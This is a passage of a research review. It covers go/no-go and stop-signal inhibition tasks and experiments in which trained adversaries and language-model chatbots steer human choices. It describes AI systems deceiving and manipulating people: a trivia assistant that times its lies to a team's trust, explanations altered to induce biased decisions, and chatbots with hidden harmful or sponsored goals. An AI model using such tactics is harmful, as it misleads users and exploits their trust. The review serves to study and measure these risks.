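Here H is the share of go trials on which the person presses, FA (false alarms) is the share of no-go trials on which they press, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, d′ is about 2.6 before and after the change, so the person has become more reluctant to press but no better at telling go trials from no-go trials.

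The other common test is the stop-signal task. Every trial calls for a response, such as pressing a left or right key to match an arrow, but on some trials a stop signal appears shortly after the arrow. The person must then cancel a response already under way. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends putting stop signals on a quarter of the trials. If stop signals are more common, people tend to wait for them instead of responding quickly.

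A successful stop produces no response that researchers can time, so they infer the speed of stopping from a model. In this model, the arrow starts a "go" process, the signal starts a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first determines whether the person presses. The computer adjusts the delay between the arrow and the signal, often by 50 milliseconds at a time, lengthening it after each successful stop and shortening it after each failure until the person fails about half the time. At that point, the two processes finish at about the same time on average. If the person's median response to an arrow takes 450 milliseconds and the signal comes 230 milliseconds after the arrow on average, stopping takes about 220 milliseconds.

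This estimate, the stop-signal reaction time, is reliable only if both processes start. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, point out that people sometimes fail to react to the arrow or the signal, and that even a few such lapses can greatly distort the result. They give the example of children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who typically stop no more slowly than other children but whose stopping times vary more. This suggests lapses of attention rather than a weak ability to stop.

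The two tasks probably measure slightly different things, although psychologists often use them interchangeably. Weber and colleagues describe the go/no-go task as a test of restraint, in which people decide whether to act, and the stop-signal task as a test of cancellation. Statistical analyses of large sets of tests tend to group the two together. But the meta-analysis *A supramodal role of the basal ganglia in memory and motor inhibition* found that they overlapped in the cortex but not in the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to control movement.

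Littman and Takács combined both tasks in one experiment and analysed the results of 51 people. Before some trials, participants saw disturbing pictures, such as images of mortal wounds. The pictures improved performance on stop-signal trials but generally made no difference to commission errors on no-go trials. If both tasks relied on a single ability, the pictures should have affected both. An adversary that causes errors in one task may therefore have little effect in the other.

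The distinction is less clear when no-go stimuli are rare and trials follow each other quickly, as in the 2020 experiment. People may then start to press before they have identified the stimulus. Weber and colleagues mention a proposal that go/no-go tasks involve cancellation only under these conditions.

### Why people press when they should hold back

*Task-irrelevant odours affect both response inhibition and response readiness* reviews evidence that people find it harder to hold back, and so make more commission errors, when no-go stimuli are rare and when trials are less than four seconds apart. Under these conditions people come to expect a go stimulus and prepare to press.

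Making no-go trials rarer also leaves fewer chances for error, which is a drawback for a designer who wants as many errors as possible. If the designer halves the number of no-go trials, the error rate on the remaining ones has to double to keep the total number of errors the same.

Recent trials affect inhibition, as do the overall proportions of go and no-go trials. In the first experiment of *Action boosts episodic memory encoding in humans*, commission errors rose steadily as the number of go trials just before a no-go trial went from zero to three. When 10 percent of trials are no-go trials and the order is random, the average run of go trials between them is nine. A designer can lengthen some of these runs and shorten others without changing the overall proportions.

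In *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population* (Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues, 2025), 389 people learned when to press and when to hold back. Their wrong presses (commission errors) came sooner than their correct ones, and they responded faster as the session went on. Some commission errors may therefore reflect a choice to favour speed over accuracy rather than an inability to stop.

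The effect of time on task is less predictable. In Dezfouli and colleagues' data, people were more likely to press wrongly on no-go trials later in the session. *Rate-Associated Differences in Within-Session Motor-Inhibitory Performance* found the reverse in a task where people responded by moving an elbow. Errors fell from block to block when stimuli came 50, 60 or 70 times a minute. At 40 a minute, people made fewer errors overall, and the number hardly changed between blocks.

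Practice could explain the improvement. For each speed, the researchers used the same sequence of stimuli in all three blocks, so participants may have learned where the no-go trials came. Boredom and tiredness make performance worse, and whether they outweigh practice probably depends on the task. A designer who assumed that people always get worse would sometimes put the no-go trials in the wrong place, which is a reason to train an adversary on data from the task it will control.

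### The pull of reward

The prospect of reward encourages people to act and the prospect of punishment discourages them from acting, even when the opposite response would be better. Psychologists call this the Pavlovian bias. It makes people find it harder to hold back when they must do so to win a reward than when they must do so to avoid a loss.

*Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias in 56 people. Participants had to learn by trial and error to press a key for two abstract pictures and hold back for two others. In each pair, one picture offered a chance to win ten points and the other carried a risk of losing ten. The correct response led to the better outcome 80 percent of the time.

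People learned to hold back more successfully when they were avoiding a loss than when they were trying to win, with estimated odds of a correct response about three times as high. The pattern reversed for pictures that called for a press, with odds about six times as high when people could win.

A common way to model the bias is to add a term to the value of pressing:

W(go) = Q(go) + πV

Q(go) is the value the person has learned for pressing. V is 1 if the picture signals a possible reward and −1 if it signals a possible loss, and π is the strength of the bias. The softmax rule then compares W(go) with the learned value of holding back.

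Suppose someone has learned that pressing is worth 0.2 and holding back 0.8, and has an inverse temperature of 3. Without the bias, they press wrongly 14 percent of the time. If π is 0.3 and the learned values stay the same, they press wrongly 29 percent of the time when a reward is on offer and 6 percent of the time under the threat of a loss.

In this model, the bias affects the choice of action. It might also affect learning, if people too readily credit their actions for rewards or fail to blame their inaction for losses. A model with biased choice fitted the data of Vahedi and colleagues best, but only slightly better than one with biased learning. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (Koutsoumpari, Algermissen and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both biases in 29 people. When the researchers aimed ultrasound at a brain region called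 the anterior insula, the learning bias weakened but the choice bias did not change.

The difference would matter to a designer because a bias in choosing can cause errors as soon as a person recognises that a reward is on offer, whereas a learning bias takes time to build up.

Burghoorn and colleagues found that people pressed more often for an immediate reward than for a delayed one, both when pressing was correct and when it was wrong. The delayed reward was 28 euros in 120 days. The immediate one was a smaller sum paid that same day, about 14 euros on average, which the researchers had adjusted until each participant found the two about equally attractive. The effect did not fade over the 200 trials, but a considerable number of participants showed no effect or the opposite one.

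In these tasks, unlike in an ordinary go/no-go task, people have to discover which pictures they should not press for. A wrong press can therefore come from not knowing the rule as well as from a failure of inhibition. The 2020 adversary used no rewards, and its participants knew the rule from the start.

### The 2020 go/no-go experiment

In the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, 35 of the 350 trials were no-go trials. (One sentence in their article gives the proportion as 90 percent, which the rest of the article shows is a mistake.) Participants received 40 cents regardless of how well they did.

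The researchers fitted the learner model to 770 people who did the task with the no-go trials in random order. They then tested the resulting open-loop adversary on 139 new people, without giving it access to their responses.

The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7, or from 2.7 to 3.3 percent of all trials. An increase of this size, 23 percent, would be very unlikely if the adversary had no effect (P < 0.001). The researchers concede that the increase may seem modest but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a bare task.

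Both averages combine commission and omission errors, because the adversary earned a point for either kind, so they don't show how much of the increase was a failure of inhibition. If all the extra errors were commission errors, people pressed wrongly on about 6 percent more of the no-go trials. But some may have been missed go trials, for example because people got bored, or became cautious after a no-go stimulus.

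### Late no-go trials, but not all at once

The adversary spread the 35 no-go trials across the whole task but placed more of them towards the end. The researchers suggest it did this because people in the original data made more errors on late no-go trials.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of wrongly pressing on a no-go trial rises steadily from 15 percent at the start of the session to 35 percent at the end. If the session has 35 no-go trials in random order, a person makes about nine commission errors. If the designer moves all 35 into the last 100 trials and the person's error rates stay the same, the number rises to about 11. Saving all the no-go trials for the end could fail if the new order lowers those rates.

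But the error rates would probably change. More than a third of the last 100 trials would be no-go trials, and the average run of go trials between them would shrink from nine to about two. People would soon stop expecting a go stimulus every time. If their error rate in that stretch fell to 20 percent, they would make only seven commission errors, fewer than under random order. The researchers also point out that people would have to stay alert for only a short time.

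The adversary therefore has to balance the benefit of moving a no-go trial later, when the person is more prone to error, against making the other late no-go trials less surprising. Spacing out the no-go trials maintains the habit of pressing. Making them rarer early on may also help the adversary, because long runs of go trials strengthen the habit before most of the no-go trials arrive.

This explanation is based on the order the adversary chose and on simulated sessions. The researchers did not test a bunched order on people or compare the adversary with a simple hand-written rule, such as "put two-thirds of the no-go trials in the second half". In the two-square task, the hand-written RaCaS program did about as well as a trained adversary. A simple rule might do as well here, since the adversary's main tactic is easy to describe.

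### How far to trust the comparison

The random order gives this experiment a better baseline than the two-square task had, but the researchers did not assign people to the two orders at random. They collected the random-order data first because they needed it to train the adversary. The people who later faced the adversary may have been a little more careless for reasons unrelated to the order of the stimuli. The effect was 2.2 errors in 350 trials, so even a small difference in carelessness would matter.

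The 770 people in the comparison group also supplied the training data, but this matters less. The adversary may have learned to exploit quirks of that group, which the new people it was tested on would tend not to share. If anything, this should have made the adversary look less effective.

The researchers also analysed only people who had made fewer than 32 errors, roughly the best three-quarters of the original sample. This limit excludes anyone who pressed on every trial, which would produce 35 errors. It is a reasonable way to exclude people who were not trying, but it probably also excluded some who were trying and found it hard to hold back. The result therefore applies to fairly careful participants and may not hold for the people most prone to such errors.

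The same limit applied to people who faced the adversary, and this could have hidden part of the adversary's effect. Someone who would have made 30 errors under random order but made 33 against the adversary would be excluded, so none of those 33 errors would be counted. The researchers could have checked for this by reporting the results for everyone, or by excluding people based on practice trials before the adversary took over.

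The evidence that the order of the stimuli increased errors is reasonable, but weaker than the low P value suggests. That value accounts for chance but not for differences in recruitment. Repeating the experiment with random assignment and counting the two kinds of error separately would resolve most of the doubts with little effort.

### What a closed-loop adversary could add

The 2020 adversary could exploit the average rise in errors towards the end of the session, but it could not adjust when one person lost concentration after 50 trials and another after 300. A closed-loop adversary could track each person's errors and place no-go trials when that person seemed most likely to press.

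Reaction times might help an adversary even more. Wrong presses tend to be fast, so someone whose presses are getting faster may be about to make one. The 2020 learner model tracked people's key presses but not their speed. An adversary that also received reaction times could wait for a series of quick presses and then show a no-go stimulus.

The stop-signal task already includes a very simple closed-loop program, the rule that adjusts the delay before the stop signal. This rule keeps most people failing on about half of the stop trials, whatever their ability, by making each stop easier or harder. A go/no-go adversary with a fixed set of stimuli can change only their order, so its effect would probably be much smaller.

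Researchers have also built closed-loop go/no-go tasks to help people. *Combining Neural and Behavioral Measures Enhances Adaptive Training* describes training meant to improve people's inhibition in quick decisions about threats. Participants pressed a button when they saw characters holding guns and held back if one was unarmed. Two of the three versions adapted the difficulty to the participant by showing up to five characters at once. An adversary could use much the same equipment to look for the conditions under which someone fails to hold back.

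A good test would randomly assign participants to one of three conditions: a random order of stimuli, the open-loop adversary or a closed-loop adversary. It would need many participants because the difference between the two adversaries may be small. If error counts had a standard deviation of 7, which seems plausible given the 2020 result, each group would need about 390 people for a difference of one error between two groups' averages to be twice its standard error.

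The gaps between trials are too short to exchange messages with a server, so the learner model would have to run in the participant's browser alongside the adversary and update before each new stimulus. This should be possible on an ordinary computer, since the 2020 learner models had at most ten units.

### Do these tasks predict self-control in daily life?

A person's score on an inhibition task is a poor guide to their self-control elsewhere. The best evidence is *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019), which came from the project that supplied the go/no-go task for the 2020 experiment. Its 522 participants completed 37 behavioural tasks and 22 questionnaires, and answered questions about their income, health, drinking, smoking and other matters.

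The researchers then tested how well the scores predicted these outcomes in people whose data they had not used to build the prediction. On average, the tasks explained 1 percent of the variation between people, and at best 6 percent. The questionnaires explained 10 percent on average and up to 29 percent.

The questionnaires may have predicted outcomes better than the tasks partly because the outcomes were also self-reported. Eisenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks "I drink heavily, therefore I am impulsive". That person's answers about impulsiveness will predict their drinking without revealing anything about its cause. But self-reporting cannot explain why the tasks predicted the outcomes so badly.

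Task scores are unstable, but that is not the main problem. When 150 of the participants repeated everything within four months, the average reliability was 0.45 for task measures and 0.80 for questionnaires, where 1 means perfect agreement. Combining related measures from different tasks produced much more stable scores, but these combined scores were the ones that explained only 1 percent. The tasks may measure something real that has little to do with drinking or debt.

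The go/no-go and stop-signal tasks did not provide evidence of a separate ability to inhibit responses. Go/no-go d′ grouped with measures of how quickly people process information, and stop-signal reaction times grouped with the time people need to see a stimulus and move. People who do well on these tasks may just be quick and attentive.

Later studies had similar results. *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict everyday goal pursuit* found that the brain's electrical responses to mistakes and to pleasant things were unrelated to how well people said they resisted everyday desires, or to whether they reached goals they had set themselves. Burghoorn and colleagues found no link between the extra presses for immediate rewards and symptoms of alcohol problems, nicotine dependence, ADHD or disordered eating, though how much faster people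 pressed for immediate rewards was related to a few measures, including hyperactivity.

Verbruggen and colleagues are more positive and cite meta-analyses that link poor performance on the stop-signal task to ADHD, substance abuse, eating disorders and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Both findings can be true, because patients may do worse than other people on average while the two groups' scores overlap so much that we can tell little about an individual from their score.

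A go/no-go score would therefore be a poor way for a designer to pick out people who are likely to gamble or drink too much, but some conditions may still weaken everyone's control. The tasks are better suited to testing whether a fast pace increases slips than to testing whether people who slip in a laboratory also slip at home. Weber and colleagues report that stopping speeds measured in different sessions agree poorly, but that the two halves of a single session agree well. The measures are therefore useful for comparing conditions within an experiment, but unreliable for describing a person.

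### Slips and decisions

A commission error is a slip, an action that goes against what the person intends at that moment. People in the go/no-go task knew the rule and had no reason to press for a blue triangle. The adversary did not change their preferences or beliefs. Someone who places another bet after a long losing streak may be making the same kind of slip, or may have decided to carry on, perhaps because they expect to win the money back.

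Slips can still do serious harm when a single action is hard to undo. A soldier who fires at an unarmed person has made the same kind of error as a participant who presses the space bar for the wrong shape. But most harmful habits consist of many actions with time to reconsider in between, so a few extra slips would add little to them unless each slip made the next action more likely.

Gambling machines resemble a go/no-go task in some ways. Players press the same button repeatedly and quickly for a possible immediate reward, and all of these conditions make it harder to withhold a response in laboratory tasks. Faster games may therefore lead to more unintended bets, but laboratory errors cannot show how often gamblers make such bets or how much this costs them.

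An experiment on this would have to separate the effect of speed on control from its other effects. Faster games allow more bets per hour, so players will lose more money even if their control is just as good. Researchers could randomly assign players to a fast or slow version with the same odds, let them set a limit beforehand, and show a clear signal when they reach it. A press within a few hundred milliseconds of the signal would probably be a slip. The game could then pause and ask whether the player wants to continue. A player who says yes after ten seconds of thought has made a decision, even if they later regret it.

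Autoplay on video services is almost the opposite of a go/no-go task. The next episode starts unless the viewer acts, so inhibiting a response doesn't help them stop watching. Autoplay is better understood as a default, one of the standard tools of choice architecture. A "next episode" button that the viewer has to click is closer to a go/no-go task. Burghoorn and colleagues mention such a button as an example of an immediate temptation, but their experiment used a game about collecting gems.

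Endless scrolling involves a repeated action that new posts can reward within a second, but it lacks a no-go stimulus, a signal that the user should stop. An extra swipe is therefore a failure of inhibition only if the user had already decided to put the phone down. To find out how often that happens, researchers could ask users to choose a stopping time in advance, show a signal at that time, and record both the swipes that follow immediately and those that come after the user has had time to think.

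## How trust and advice are exploited

An adversary can also steer people by gaining their trust. In the third experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, the adversary played a money game with each participant, who decided how much to hand over to it.

### The trust game

The game has ten rounds. The participant plays the investor, who receives 20 units at the start of each round and may send any number of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. The adversary plays the trustee and returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. Participants earned one cent for every unit they finished with, plus a fixed 40 cents.

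Suppose the investor sends 10 units and keeps 10. The trustee receives 30, and the round can end in five ways:

| Share returned | Investor's units | Trustee's units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 75% | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 |

An investor who sends nothing keeps 20 units. Whatever amount the investor sends, they profit only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled sum.

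The researchers collected data for the learner model by having 232 people play with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. People generally invested more after the trustee returned a larger share in the previous round. A trustee can exploit this habit, but every repayment costs it money.

The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and tested it on 209 people. It returned large shares at first, then cut them sharply. In the last round it returned nothing, because there were no later investments to encourage. When someone invested only about four units in an early round, it sometimes returned as much as 75 percent.

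Generosity costs the trustee less when the investment is small. Returning 75 percent instead of 25 costs it six units when the person invests four, but would cost 30 if the person invested 20. If the trustee later returns only 25 percent, it keeps 2.25 units for each unit the person invests. It therefore recovers the six units once the person has invested about three units more, over all the remaining rounds, than they otherwise would have.

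This adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee, but that alone does not show that it won people's trust. The random trustee returned half the money on average, so a trustee that received the same investments but kept more of them would also have earned more. The researchers did not test a simple rule, such as returning half for seven rounds and nothing for the last three, so it is unclear how much the training added. They also collected the data from the random games first, as in the go/no-go experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

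### The same method with a fair goal

A second adversary, tested on 155 people, tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. If the investor sends I units and the trustee returns a share x of the tripled sum, the investor ends the round with 20 − I + 3Ix and the trustee with 3I(1 − x). These are equal when

x = 2/3 − 10/(3I)

When a person invests 10 units, both players earn 20 if the adversary returns one third. When the person invests 20 units, both earn 30 if it returns half. The adversary came close to this rule, returning about 30 percent on average when people invested around 10 units.

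If the investor sends fewer than five units, no repayment can make the round equal, because the investor already has more than the trustee before any repayment. In early rounds, the adversary responded to such small investments with large repayments. This temporarily widened the gap but encouraged people to invest more, and the adversary could even out the totals later.

People invested more as the game went on, and the final gap in earnings was smaller than with the random or the profit-seeking trustee, so the same method had served a cooperative aim. But the adversary's score did not directly reward making people better off. If someone had invested five units every round and received nothing back, both players would have earned 15 units a round, and the adversary would have got a perfect score.

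Both adversaries could be generous early on, so a few good repayments told an investor little about which one they were facing.

### Altering the explanation that comes with advice

AI systems that give advice often explain it, and a designer can alter the explanation while leaving the advice unchanged. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this in four tasks. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or if a text was toxic. They saw an AI system's answer and a number for each feature of the case, such as age or occupation. The number showed how strongly that feature had pushed the system towards or away from its answer.

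The researchers first recorded the decisions of 272 people who saw ordinary explanations or randomly altered ones. They then fitted a small neural network for each task, and the networks correctly predicted between 65 and 79 percent of the decisions. These networks were simpler than the learner models of 2020 because they had no memory of earlier decisions.

A program then searched for explanations that would produce the decision the designer wanted. It started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted that decision. The numbers still had to add up in favour of the AI system's answer, so the explanation would seem to support it.

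Suppose the system predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and the designer wants people to disagree. The program cannot make the numbers add up to the opposite answer, but it can show her occupation as a strong reason for doubt and spread the support for the prediction thinly over her other features. The program does not need access to the AI system, so anyone who controls what appears on the screen could use it.

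In the hostile version, the program pushed people to treat groups unequally, for example by judging that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. The researchers compared the groups' rates of false positives (such as wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend) and false negatives (such as wrongly predicting that they would not). The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives in the income and reoffending tasks, and the gap in false negatives in the text-bias task. In the toxicity task, the gap in false positives also widened, but the result was only borderline significant. Each task showed an effect on only one of the two measures, so this is fairly modest evidence that the method works in general.

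The friendly version steered people towards more accurate answers. The researchers estimated the best answer by combining people's unaided judgements with the AI system's, then altered the explanations to favour that answer. Accuracy improved significantly in every task except toxicity, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) later pointed out that an explanation matching a person's own criteria can steer their decision, especially if the explanation is inaccurate but plausible. For example, someone who always checks a borrower's income first might readily accept an explanation that puts income at the top, even if the system relied on something else. Yang and colleagues describe this influence as dependent on context.

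### An assistant that misleads a team

An assistant that gives advice repeatedly has to keep its users' trust, so the trivia assistant that Musaffar and colleagues built timed its wrong answers according to how much the team trusted it.

After each question, the three teammates discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right, so it did best by trusting the members who were correct. The assistant usually answered correctly in the early rounds and began its attack later. When it lied, it backed a wrong answer from the person with the best record so far, so that the answer had a credible supporter.

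Much like the profit-seeking trustee, which gave up money to encourage later investments, this assistant gave up chances to mislead to stay believable. Both versions of the assistant harmed the teams' results, but people gave it fewer points as they saw more of its mistakes.

The researchers measured the harm by comparing each team's scores before and after the attack began. Tiredness or harder questions could also have lowered the later scores, and a comparison group with an honest assistant throughout would have ruled out these explanations.

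The teams learned the correct answer after every round, which limited how long a lie could mislead them. People who take advice about a pension or a medical treatment may wait years to find out whether it was good, and some never do. An assistant giving such advice could mislead people more often before losing their trust.

### Chatbots with a hidden objective

The adversaries described so far used models fitted to people's behaviour in a particular task. A designer can also give a language model a goal and let it talk to people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 233 people.

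Each participant considered three hypothetical problems, either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that possibly did not exist, one that exceeded the budget, or one with a low initial price and high subscription fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

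Participants rated the four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an AI agent. All three agents ran on the language model GPT-4o. The neutral agent tried to help the participant. The manipulative agent secretly promoted one of the harmful options. The third agent had the same hidden objective and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

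In the emotional problems, people shifted to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the manipulative agent, 41.5 percent with the agent that had the list of tactics, and 12.8 percent with the neutral agent.

The financial figures are less clear because the abstract and results section differed within the same version of the paper. The abstract gave 62.3 percent for the manipulative agent and 35.8 percent for the neutral one, while the results section gave 61.4 and 28.3 percent. Both gave 59.6 percent for the agent with tactics. The results section is probably right, because its standardised effect size of 0.68 matches its own percentages and not those in the abstract.

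The latest abstract replaces the percentages with odds ratios. For the two manipulative agents, these are 5.24 and 7.96 in the financial problems, and 5.52 and 5.71 in the emotional ones. An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio between the percentages of people who shifted. In the emotional problems, 42.3 percent is 3.3 times 12.8 percent, but the odds ratio is about 5.

The list of tactics therefore added little to the hidden objective, possibly because GPT-4o had already learned such tactics from its training text. Besides this objective, the simpler manipulative agent had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before replying. The trial shows that a designer does not need to supply a list of tactics, but it does not show how well an agent would do without those scores and instructions.

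The comparison is a good one because all three groups, including the one with the neutral agent, talked with an AI system. But participants chose for an imaginary person and lost nothing if they chose badly. The latest abstract accordingly calls the findings preliminary.

### Steering people towards a product

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, an experiment published in April 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

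Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. Others asked a chatbot, which either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or actively promoted them. In another group, the chatbot promoted the books with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label. In the last group, it had instructions to promote them without participants noticing.

| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book |
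|---|---|
| Higher position in search results | 22.4% |
| First position in the chatbot's list | 26.8% |
| Active persuasion by the chatbot | 61.2% |
| Active persuasion with a warning and labels | 55.5% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% |

Position alone had little effect. People were not significantly easier to steer with the chatbot's neutral list than with the search page. What the chatbot wrote about the books was what steered them. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce this influence, while the instruction to be subtle roughly halved its effect above the 20 percent baseline. Five language models from different companies produced similar results.

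Participants made a real choice with low stakes. They could then swap their book for one dollar, and around two-thirds did. The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no clear sign that the chatbot had persuaded people to choose books they valued less. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group.

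People probably had no firm opinion about most of the books in the catalogue. Someone who has already decided what to buy may be much harder to sway. Steering would also do more harm if the sponsored products were worse than the rest, but here the researchers picked them at random.

The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports an experiment on investments in which the quality of the choice was easier to judge. Biased AI recommendations could turn people away from the best option even if they would have chosen well on their own. Fabian Herweg, one of the economists behind the study, argues that telling customers that AI is used is not enough, because the objective built into the system is what matters.

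A chatbot can also influence purchases when nobody has given it a hidden goal. In a study described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries had made the reviews sound more positive, and a seller could benefit from this without having designed it.

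### The largest test so far

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants could commit part of a real bonus, or believed that they could.

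One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another had only the goal, along with instructions not to deceive people or invent facts. A third group did not talk to an AI system and instead read cards that argued for one side. The study's counts give these percentages:

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
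| Switched to the promoted fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Invested some of a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated some of a bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Gave up some of a bonus to try the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The rows about switching include only people who had at first preferred the other fund or supplement. Both versions of the model significantly outperformed the cards on the first three outcomes. The differences in donations and supplement trials were not significant, and neither version made people significantly more likely to ask for a financial or health adviser.

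Giving the model only a goal often worked as well as telling it to manipulate. The clearest exception was health, where only the model told to manipulate got significantly more people to switch than the cards did. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement, the model given only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen that preference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it a duller adviser, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

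The researchers used another language model to count manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent from the version given only a goal. But the version told to manipulate changed beliefs and actions no more than the other. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing, although this may partly be because the model used such appeals on people who were already resisting.

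These experiments measure something different from the 2025 trial. Because the comparison group read cards, the results combine the effect of the hidden goal with the effect of being able to ask questions. The investment task was fairly technical, so a conversation may have helped people more than cards did, whichever fund the model favoured. A comparison group that talked to a neutral model would have separated the two effects. The cards were also one-sided and persuaded some people themselves, so the table shows only how much more the conversations persuaded people than the cards did.

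Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test in one country or on one topic is therefore a weak guide to the model's effects in other countries or on other topics.

### A fitted model or only a goal

The designers of these experiments needed very different amounts of information about people.

| Steering method | Data from the task beforehand | What the designer controls |
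|---|---|---|
| Trust-game adversary | Ten-round games by 232 people | The size of each repayment |
| Altered explanations | 15 decisions each from 42 to 80 people per task | The numbers shown with the advice |
| Team assistant | Earlier rounds of the trivia game | Whether each answer is right |
| Chatbot with a hidden goal | None | Everything the chatbot writes |

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text how people argue, reassure and sell, so its designer can start with a few sentences of instructions. The model can also respond to doubts as a person raises them. The trust-game adversary, by contrast, could communicate only through five levels of repayment, and it needed data to predict how people would react to them.

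Chatbots produced some of the largest shifts in people's choices, but that does not make them better at finding weaknesses, because some of the reasons they gave may have been good. Someone who picks a sponsored book because the chatbot described it well has not necessarily made a mistake. In the two-square task, the adversary could not offer any argument, so the shift must have come largely from how people respond to rewards. The simpler experiments are therefore better evidence of specific weaknesses, though the chatbot conversations are closer to how people now get advice.

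Researchers have not settled whether a chatbot would gain much from a model of the individual. Akbulut and colleagues cite one large study in which personalisation made political messages only slightly more persuasive and factual detail mattered more. In another study they cite, messages matched to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better. None of the chatbot experiments described here compared an agent that had a fitted model of the person with one that did not. Researchers could make this comparison by giving two otherwise identical agents the same goal and giving only one of them a running estimate of how much the person trusts it.

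A language model can also simulate the people a chatbot will talk to. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had 1,100 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot. They then gave the participants' demographic details and transcripts to models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5, which accurately reproduced the group's biases. A designer could use these simulations to test a chatbot's approach before real people talk to it.

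## Whether people notice that they are being steered

When a hidden program steers someone, that person might notice that something is odd, that somebody has a goal, what that goal is, or that their own choices have changed. It is possible to notice one of these and miss the rest. A book buyer may find a chatbot strangely enthusiastic without suspecting a sponsor, or may spot the sponsor and still believe the chatbot made no difference to the purchase. Researchers have measured only some of this:

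| Experiment | Something is odd | Somebody has a goal | What the goal is | Own choices have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a harmful hidden goal | Not measured | Only if people mentioned it | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chatbot that promoted books | Asked about bias | Asked about promotion | Asked which books | Not measured |
| Altered explanations | Indirectly, through ratings | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
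| Reward timing | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

People find it especially hard to notice a change in their own choices, because they never see what they would have chosen otherwise. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot's active promotion roughly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book, compared with chance. If the promotion put nobody off, it changed the choices of about two-thirds of those who picked a sponsored book. Researchers can work this out by comparing groups, but an individual buyer cannot tell whether the promotion changed their choice.

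### What people mentioned without a direct question

After the 2025 trial of chatbots with a harmful hidden goal, Sabour and colleagues asked participants for their overall impressions and counted the answers that mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

| Agent | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 of 40 (0%) | 1 of 39 (2.6%) |
| Manipulative | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) |
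| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 11 of 38 (28.9%) | 4 of 41 (9.8%) |

Nobody asked participants whether the agent had a hidden motive, so these figures don't measure how many people detected one. Some people may have suspected one and not thought it worth mentioning. Others may have become suspicious only when they looked back on the conversation after making their choices.

In the financial problems, only the agent with the list of tactics clearly drew more such comments than the neutral agent. The result for the simpler manipulative agent was borderline, and the difference between five people and 11 could easily be chance. In the emotional problems, no difference was statistically significant. The list of tactics may have made the agent more conspicuous in financial conversations, even though it hardly increased its influence.

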